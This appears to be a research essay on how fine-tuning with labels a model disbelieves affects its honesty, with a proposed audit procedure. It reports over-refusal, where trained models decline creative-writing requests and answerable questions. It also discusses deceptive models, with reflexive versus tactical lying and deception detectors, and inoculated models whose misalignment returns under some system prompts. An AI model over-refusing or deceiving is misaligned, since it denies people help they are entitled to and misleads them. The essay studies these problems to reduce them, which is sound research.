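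Measures of belief can also give conflicting results after training. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on very wrong answers, their probe became worse at distinguishing such answers from correct ones, as if the model had begun to accept them. But the model still gave the correct options higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

### Reflexes and lies

Even a perfect probe would not show whether a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes was conditioned or tactical deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw this distinction in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, and argue that standard fine-tuning is about "shaping a model's actions, not beliefs". Conditioned deception is learned from past rewards, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has led to playtime in the garden, without any thought about what its owner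 believes. Tactical deception is meant to influence what someone else believes, as when a poker player bluffs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably doing something closer to conditioned deception.

On this view, the Sydney model might say "Canberra" as a reflex, without intending to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues add that training might teach a model that the cue changes which answer is right. The quirky models illustrate this difficulty because some of their prompts ask what Bob thinks, which makes Bob's mistake the correct answer.

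A reflex can still mislead people who rely on the model's statements. Smith and colleagues consider broadening the detector's target to any statement the model believes to be false. They think this may be promising but warn that reflexes, role-play and shifting beliefs cause similar problems for this approach.

Their claim about actions and beliefs also looks too strong as a general rule. In *Believe It or Not*, probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false after document training. Yang and Jia found that representations changed after training on very short labels. Smith and colleagues accept that document training can sometimes implant beliefs, but say researchers must check each case.

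They also suggest a test for reflexes, which should persist when circumstances change in ways that would matter to someone with the relevant belief. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably not trying to deceive. Conversation is a poor setting for such tests because a chatbot's only actions are its words. A model that says "Canberra" and then, as an agent arranging a diplomat's move, searches for houses in Sydney would be much clearer evidence.

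### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to have probed a model before and after training on correct labels that it disbelieved. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison for false labels, using correct ones only as controls.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because its labels were correct. Six pre-trained models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock then fine-tuned one of them, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correct judgements of news texts. Adding the judgements improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them for chat messages. Probe results at the positions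 of the text itself changed little.

A probe trained on news texts in the original model also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, which explains the reversal. The labels seem to have connected the model's answers to a signal it already had, which worked for news but failed for chat. A modest number of correct labels can therefore change how a model reports what it represents, including on texts unlike those in training. But this is not quite the same as the Sydney case, because the model had no steady belief about who wrote each text.

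Such changes can also make a model more truthful. Several of the pre-trained models judged negated statements poorly, even though probes on their activations could classify those statements as true or false almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the models' answers.

To test disbelieved labels directly, researchers would start with questions that a model consistently gets wrong and whose correct answers they have checked. They would also need a probe that avoids the known confounds and scores the model's wrong answers above the right ones before any training. Without that check, a probe that scores the right answers higher after training could just be tracking the truth rather than the model's beliefs.

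They would then train one copy of the model on the correct answers and another on an equal number of correct labels that it already believes. The second copy shows how much fine-tuning shifts the scores regardless of the labels:

effect = change in margin with disbelieved labels − change in margin with believed labels

Suppose the margin for Canberra rises from −2 to 0.5 in the first copy and from −2 to −1.6 in the second. The effect is 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, so most of the first copy's change comes from the label. If the first copy's margin rises only to −1.7 while it says "Canberra", the effect is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and it probably still holds its original belief.

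Researchers should calculate these margins with both the original probe and one refitted after training, using wordings absent from the training set. They would also need related statements, to detect whether the model has learned only isolated answers, and a second set of mistaken beliefs that training did not cover. If the model starts giving the answer key's answers to questions about that second set while its margins remain negative, its reporting rule has changed. Steering could then test whether the probe's direction still influences the model's behavior.

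All of this requires access to a model's activations, which the researchers who trained GPT-4.1 to admit false answers did not have. Repeating their exam experiment on an open model, with a checked answer key, would show whether the verdicts that matched the truth changed the model's beliefs.

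## Designing training data around what the model believes

Developers must decide what to do with disbelieved labels before such experiments are done. They can leave these labels out, replace them with refusals, or supply evidence for them in the prompt. They can also teach the model the fact first, explain in the prompt why they want the answer, or give the model a separate place to report what it believes. Most of the evidence on these options comes from unknown labels, or from data that mixes unknown and disbelieved ones.

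### Leaving out labels the model does not hold

The simplest option is to train only on claims the model already accepts. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, tested this on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters on text from Wikipedia (their "gold" data) or on each model's own writing about the same subjects. They split each text into individual claims, removed some of them, and had another model combine the rest into a new text.

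They used two filters to choose the claims. The external filter kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it, and the internal filter kept a claim if a probe on the model's activations classified it as true. Shorter texts tend to be more accurate, so they kept the same number of claims in each version. The results for Mistral 7B on biographies were:

| Training text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per answer | Refusals |
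|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own writing, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own writing, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own writing, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own writing with the internal filter beat training on Wikipedia for every model and subject, by 12 to 37 percentage points. The internal filter also did at least as well as the external filter in every case, even though the external filter produced more accurate training text.

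Much of the improvement comes from writing less. Keeping randomly chosen claims was enough to raise accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%. The untrained model made roughly 19 correct claims per biography, while the best of the trained models made about 8 and refused 29% of the time. The probe also doesn't measure only belief, because Newman and colleagues trained it on claims sorted by whether Wikipedia supported them.

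Becker and colleagues test belief more directly by questioning the model. In their method, Recall Rewrite, another model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim stays in the training data if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims in their data passed. After training on the rewritten data, 56% of the claims in Qwen 3 4B's biographies had support, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the number of supported claims fell by half, and the model declined to write biographies of 252 of the 500 people. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing.

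A developer can also keep the labels but limit what the model learns from them. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts ended at 93%, compared with 78% when they updated the whole model. With general instruction data, this restriction reduced how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers from 51% to 47%.

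All of these methods remove the pressure to contradict a belief, and strictly following Christiano and colleagues' advice on comparisons would too. However, the model that mistakenly believes the answer is Sydney would still give that answer.

### Replacing unknown labels with refusals

If a model has no steady answer to a question, "I don't know" is a more honest label than the correct answer. The danger is that the model will also start to decline questions it can answer. Yang and colleagues measure the two effects separately:

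prudence = questions now declined / questions now declined or answered wrongly, among those the model did not get right before

over-conservativeness = questions now declined / all questions the model got right before

Suppose a model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and now declines 60 of those. Its over-conservativeness is 10%. If it now declines 285 of the other 400, gets 95 wrong and answers 20 correctly, its prudence is 285 / 380, or 75%.

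Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it refuse many questions it could answer. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) trained a comparison model to say "I don't know" to real questions that the base model could not answer. It declined 85% of new questions of that kind, but also 36% of the questions it did know. Refusals can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an explicit instruction to admit ignorance. Without that instruction at test time, the model failed on every unanswerable question.

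Refusal labels work much less well on errors that come from strong associations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. They counted an error as associated if blocking the model's attention to the subject's name changed the answer probabilities more than it did, on average, for correct answers.

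They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it got right. The model refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors, but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training the model to refuse questions with associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

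"Sydney" is probably an error of this kind, since any model has seen Sydney and Australia together many times. Cheang and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so they cannot say how consistent the errors were. But the associated errors had highly concentrated probabilities, as one would expect of consistent answers.

The refusal label "I don't know" is also one the Sydney model disbelieves, because the model does have an answer and would be falsely reporting that it doesn't. The rule that Yang and colleagues use would still assign that label.

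### Putting the evidence in the prompt

A developer can attach an extract from an atlas and ask which city it gives as Australia's capital. "Canberra" then accurately reports the source, even if the model thinks the atlas is wrong. Training on this label should also change the model's beliefs very little. If the extract raises the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.05 to 0.95, the loss falls from 4.3 bits to 0.07 before any training.

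The wording of a question determines whether the model has to assert the answer itself or only report what a source says. Even if the prompt includes an atlas, "What is the capital of Australia?" calls for the model's own assertion, while "Which city does this atlas give as the capital of Australia?" calls only for a report of what the atlas says.

Two studies show how developers might build such data. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) puts both helpful and unhelpful documents into training prompts, and uses a refusal as the label when neither the model nor the documents supply the answer. *PrismRAG* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B with search documents in the prompt, then tested it without any. Hallucinations became much less common on all four sets of factual questions, and the overall factuality score improved on three. So training a model with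 evidence in the prompt need not make it worse at answering without evidence. But the recipe also trained the model to reason and to ignore distracting documents, so the evidence may not account for all of the improvement.

This option takes little effort and suits products that already look things up. But a model that learns to report what its sources say will do so even when they are wrong, and the method doesn't make a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital answer "Canberra" when it has no atlas to consult.

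### Teaching the fact before the answer

A model has to be able to state some facts without a source. For those, developers can train it on documents to change its belief, test whether the belief has changed, and only then train it to assert the fact.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of this order called Prereq-Tune. They first trained one small set of added weights on statements of fact, each paraphrased several times. They then froze those weights and trained a second set on the task itself, such as writing biographies. Because the model had already learned the facts, this second stage did not push it toward making things up. Finally, they removed the first set of weights and tested the model on tasks about real people.

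When the training data used invented people, 45.3% of the claims in the resulting biographies were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Fine-tuning on the same invented people without the first stage gave 15.4%. The gain on short questions was much smaller, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

A second test showed that the trained skill uses whatever facts the model holds. Liu and colleagues made two sets of fact weights with conflicting facts about the same invented people, none of whom appeared in the skill weights' training data. For example, one set described Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect. The model's answers matched whichever set they had plugged in about 95% of the time. Honest training should produce something close to this, with answers that change when the model's knowledge changes.

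Removing the fact weights also removes the facts. The final model could answer only 4% of questions about its training facts, compared with 58% for a model trained on them directly. A developer who wants the model to learn that Canberra is Australia's capital would have to keep those weights. The training facts were also about invented people, so they didn't contradict anything the model believed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a few paraphrased statements could replace a belief that the capital is Sydney.

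Self-distillation penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions, which could protect its other knowledge while it learns the new fact. When Kaplan and colleagues used it on general instruction data, accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 points without the penalty, and an automated judge rated the answers slightly higher. With a disbelieved label, the penalty also works against the correction, because the earlier copy gives Sydney a probability of 0.90. Making the copy after document training has changed the belief should avoid this.

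The cost of the documents is reasonable for a few important facts but not for every entry in a large answer key.

### Explaining why the answer is wanted

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the behaviour the developer does not want the model to learn. The developer leaves the instruction out after training. The idea is that if the model behaves badly in training because the prompt asked for it, it is less likely to learn to behave that way in general.

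Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings, one quite close to the problem of disbelieved labels. They trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which a user proposes a solution and the model confirms it and works through the steps. The user was always right, so every label was correct, but the model still learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model in the training prompt that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this habit, with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem.

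When the model disbelieves a label, the added instruction might be "Give the answer in the reference key, whether or not you agree with it." The model would then be following an instruction when it answers "Canberra", so training would be less likely to teach it to contradict its beliefs whenever someone asks a question.

Choosing the instruction may be difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Small changes in wording also matter: "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". But no instruction will make a model answer "Canberra" if it can't predict what the key contains. The method therefore seems better suited to disagreements that the model can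 foresee, such as when it believes a drug works but knows that medical boards reject it.

Inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that models inoculated against emergent misalignment behaved normally by default, but that the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt that asked for the replies of a well-known person from the twentieth century. The models never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. They gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt and 13% of the time with some other system prompts.

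A model inoculated with "Give the answer in the reference key" might similarly keep predicting the key in anything that looks like an exam. It might also keep saying Sydney everywhere else, because the instruction gives it a reason to say Canberra that has nothing to do with Australia. The method protects honesty by making the correction less likely to generalize.

Developers can limit the side effects by adding the instruction only where it is needed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared this selective approach with ordinary inoculation under six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait appeared less often with the selective approach in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. To be selective, a developer has to know which labels the model disbelieves.

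### Giving belief its own channel

OpenAI's confession training lets a model say one thing in its answer and then report separately on whether the answer was any good. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking. They trained the model with reinforcement learning as usual, but sometimes asked for a confession after its answer. The confession had to list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, say how well it met them, and point out anything uncertain. Another model then rewarded the confession for being complete and accurate.

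On five tests of hallucination, the model hallucinated in about 42% of cases and admitted it in 93% of those. It also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. In eleven of twelve tests of various kinds of misbehaviour, it confessed at least half the time.

With such a channel, the Sydney model could use a disbelieved label honestly by answering "Canberra" and then reporting that it had given the expected answer but believes the capital is Sydney. The confession would have to be graded against the model's beliefs. Grading it against the facts would mark "I believe the capital is Sydney" as an error and so train the model to misreport its belief. The choice of standard mattered in Li and colleagues' exam experiment, where most of the transfer disappeared when the verdicts matched the truth instead of the model's belief. The grader would need a record of the model's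 answers from before training, and that record would go out of date as training changed the beliefs.

Confessions can't reveal sincere mistakes. If a model says Sydney and believes it, it has nothing to confess, and the summary makes the same point about behaviour a model doesn't know is wrong. Confessions also don't help users who read only the answer. Self-report fine-tuning has similar aims, but the invented errors in its training data make the model less accurate.

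### Rewards computed from an answer key

Reinforcement learning can also use an answer key, by scoring the model's own answers. Usually a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

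The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. To make abstaining better whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. A model that gives 1848 a probability of 0.40 as the date of a treaty would average 0.40 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.4 points by naming that year under the 75% threshold, so it should abstain. Kang and colleagues' rewards of +2 and −3 imply a threshold of 60%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt, so that one model can be cautious or bold as the task requires.

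Models still present many guesses as facts. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were also a poor guide to accuracy, since 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones were wrong. Some questions left out information needed to identify their subject. When models answered these anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 5.7% of cases.

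A penalty for wrong answers helps when the model is unsure, but it may make matters worse when the model has a steady wrong belief. Under the 75% threshold, the Sydney model's confidence implies an average score of 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.6 points for answering Sydney, but that answer loses 3 points every time. The penalty also widens the gap between Canberra and Sydney from 1 point to 4, which increases the pressure to contradict the belief. The model will produce Canberra at least once in eight attempts only about a third of the time. If it tries "I don't know" before Canberra, it will learn to decline a question it believes it can answer. It therefore seems sensible to leave such questions out of the reward until other training has corrected the belief.

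### Whether this entrenches the model's errors

The main objection to designing training data around a model's beliefs is that it leaves the model's mistakes in place. This is largely correct, and training on the model's own writing can even reinforce those mistakes. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that text that matches a model's knowledge may still be false. Newman and colleagues say their method would mostly teach a model to refuse questions in a field it knows nothing about. They also worry that the model might refuse more often when asked about people from groups it has learned less about.

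If a model's activations contain better answers than it gives, developers might be able to extract those answers and use them to correct the model, either without an answer key or with one that covers only easy questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on Llama 3.1 under three conditions that standard tests leave out.

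The first problem was a feature that stands out more than truth does. When the task was to sort politicians' statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The second was unbalanced data, such as a set of computer commands in which 99% or all of the training examples were safe. The third was questions without a definite answer, tested by mixing mathematics problems with political opinions and checking whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly.

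The first two conditions are common in ordinary fine-tuning data. Most labels match what the model believes, and popular misconceptions may well stand out more than the truth. Internal signals are also weakest on the errors that most need correcting. Cheang and colleagues' best probe on Llama had an AUC of 0.93 for telling unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors.

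Developers therefore still need trusted labels, and the most valuable are often those that a belief filter would remove. Developers can use the whole answer key to find where the model is wrong and decide which facts to teach it, but train it how to answer questions using only labels that it has come to believe.

### An audit of 1,000 examples

To apply this, a developer must find out which labels the model disbelieves. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 questions with short factual answers. Before training, the developer asks the model each question ten times in neutral wording and sorts the results:

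| What the ten answers look like | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight match the label | 620 | Train on the label |
| Some match the label, but fewer than eight | 180 | Train on the label, perhaps with a statement of confidence |
| None match, and the wrong answers vary | 130 | Put the evidence in the prompt, or use "I don't know" |
| At least eight give the same wrong answer | 70 | Check the label, then teach the fact or leave it out |

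Training on the 620 labels that match the model's beliefs is safe and somewhat useful, because it reinforces honest answers. The 180 mixed examples resemble Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown facts, which made the best training data in their experiment. For a question the model answers correctly six times out of ten, the label could also begin "I'm about 60% confident", a format that Yang and colleagues propose.

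For the 130 scattered examples, the choice depends on whether the model will have a search tool. If it will, putting the evidence in the prompt gives it practice at answering from evidence, which it will have to do anyway. If it won't, refusals are reasonable, but the developer should use them sparingly and watch for over-refusal. Cheang and colleagues saw over-refusal with a training set that was half refusals, while 130 refusals would be only 13% of this set.

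A rule based only on accuracy would replace all 200 labels in the last two groups with "I don't know". In 35% of those cases, the model would learn to deny having an answer that it gives almost every time.

The 70 steady disagreements need the most work. Ten samples can mislead, so the developer should first repeat the test with reworded questions. A model that gives one wrong answer half the time has about a 5% chance of giving it at least eight times in ten, but only a 0.3% chance of reaching that threshold in both rounds. The Sydney model, which gives its wrong answer 90% of the time, would reach it in both rounds about 86% of the time.

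The next step is to check the 70 labels, because consistent disagreement from the model is a good way to find mistakes in an answer key. At ten minutes each, this would take about twelve hours. If 15 labels turn out to be wrong and the model right, those 15 questions join the first group once their labels are corrected.

That leaves 55 correct labels that the model disbelieves. Writing documents for all of them would cost about $4,400 at Slocum and colleagues' rate of $80 a claim, so the developer might write them only for facts where an error could hurt someone. After training on the documents, the model should be tested on whether it answers related questions correctly and uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. If it passes, it no longer disbelieves the label, and the example can go into the fine-tuning set. If it fails, or if the fact isn't worth the expense, the developer can put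 the evidence in the prompt or leave the example out. Inoculation is a fallback for labels that must stay in the set and that the model can foresee.

To see what the training did, the developer needs to test the model on questions left out of training. Steady errors are the hardest to collect. If they occur on 7% of questions, finding 100 of them takes about 1,500 more questions, and checking the labels may rule some out. A small set can miss a real change. If none of 100 held-out errors switches to the key's answer, the true rate of switching is probably below 3%, but if none of 20 switches, it could be as high as about 14%.

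As in the probe experiment proposed earlier, the developer also needs a second copy of the model, trained with believed labels in place of the 55, and can then compare the two copies on:

- accuracy on questions that the model knew before, to detect forgetting
- prudence and over-conservativeness
- the corrected facts, in related questions and in practical tasks
- the steady errors that training did not touch
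- honesty under pressure, with a test such as MASK

Each comparison should use several styles of prompt. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on known facts and another on unknown ones. On plain questions, the first was 13.7 points more accurate. When the prompt included solved examples, the difference fell to about 3 points, so a developer who tested only that way would have missed most of the damage. The comparison should also include exam-like prompts and any instruction the developer used for inoculation.

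The untouched errors most directly test whether the model has learned to predict the answer key. Suppose the first copy now gives the key's answer to 20 of the 100 and the second copy to 2. If the first copy also uses those new answers in practical tasks, the training may have helped it recall facts it already had. If it says Canberra in the test but looks for the embassy in Sydney in a practical task, the developer should remove the 55 labels and retrain.
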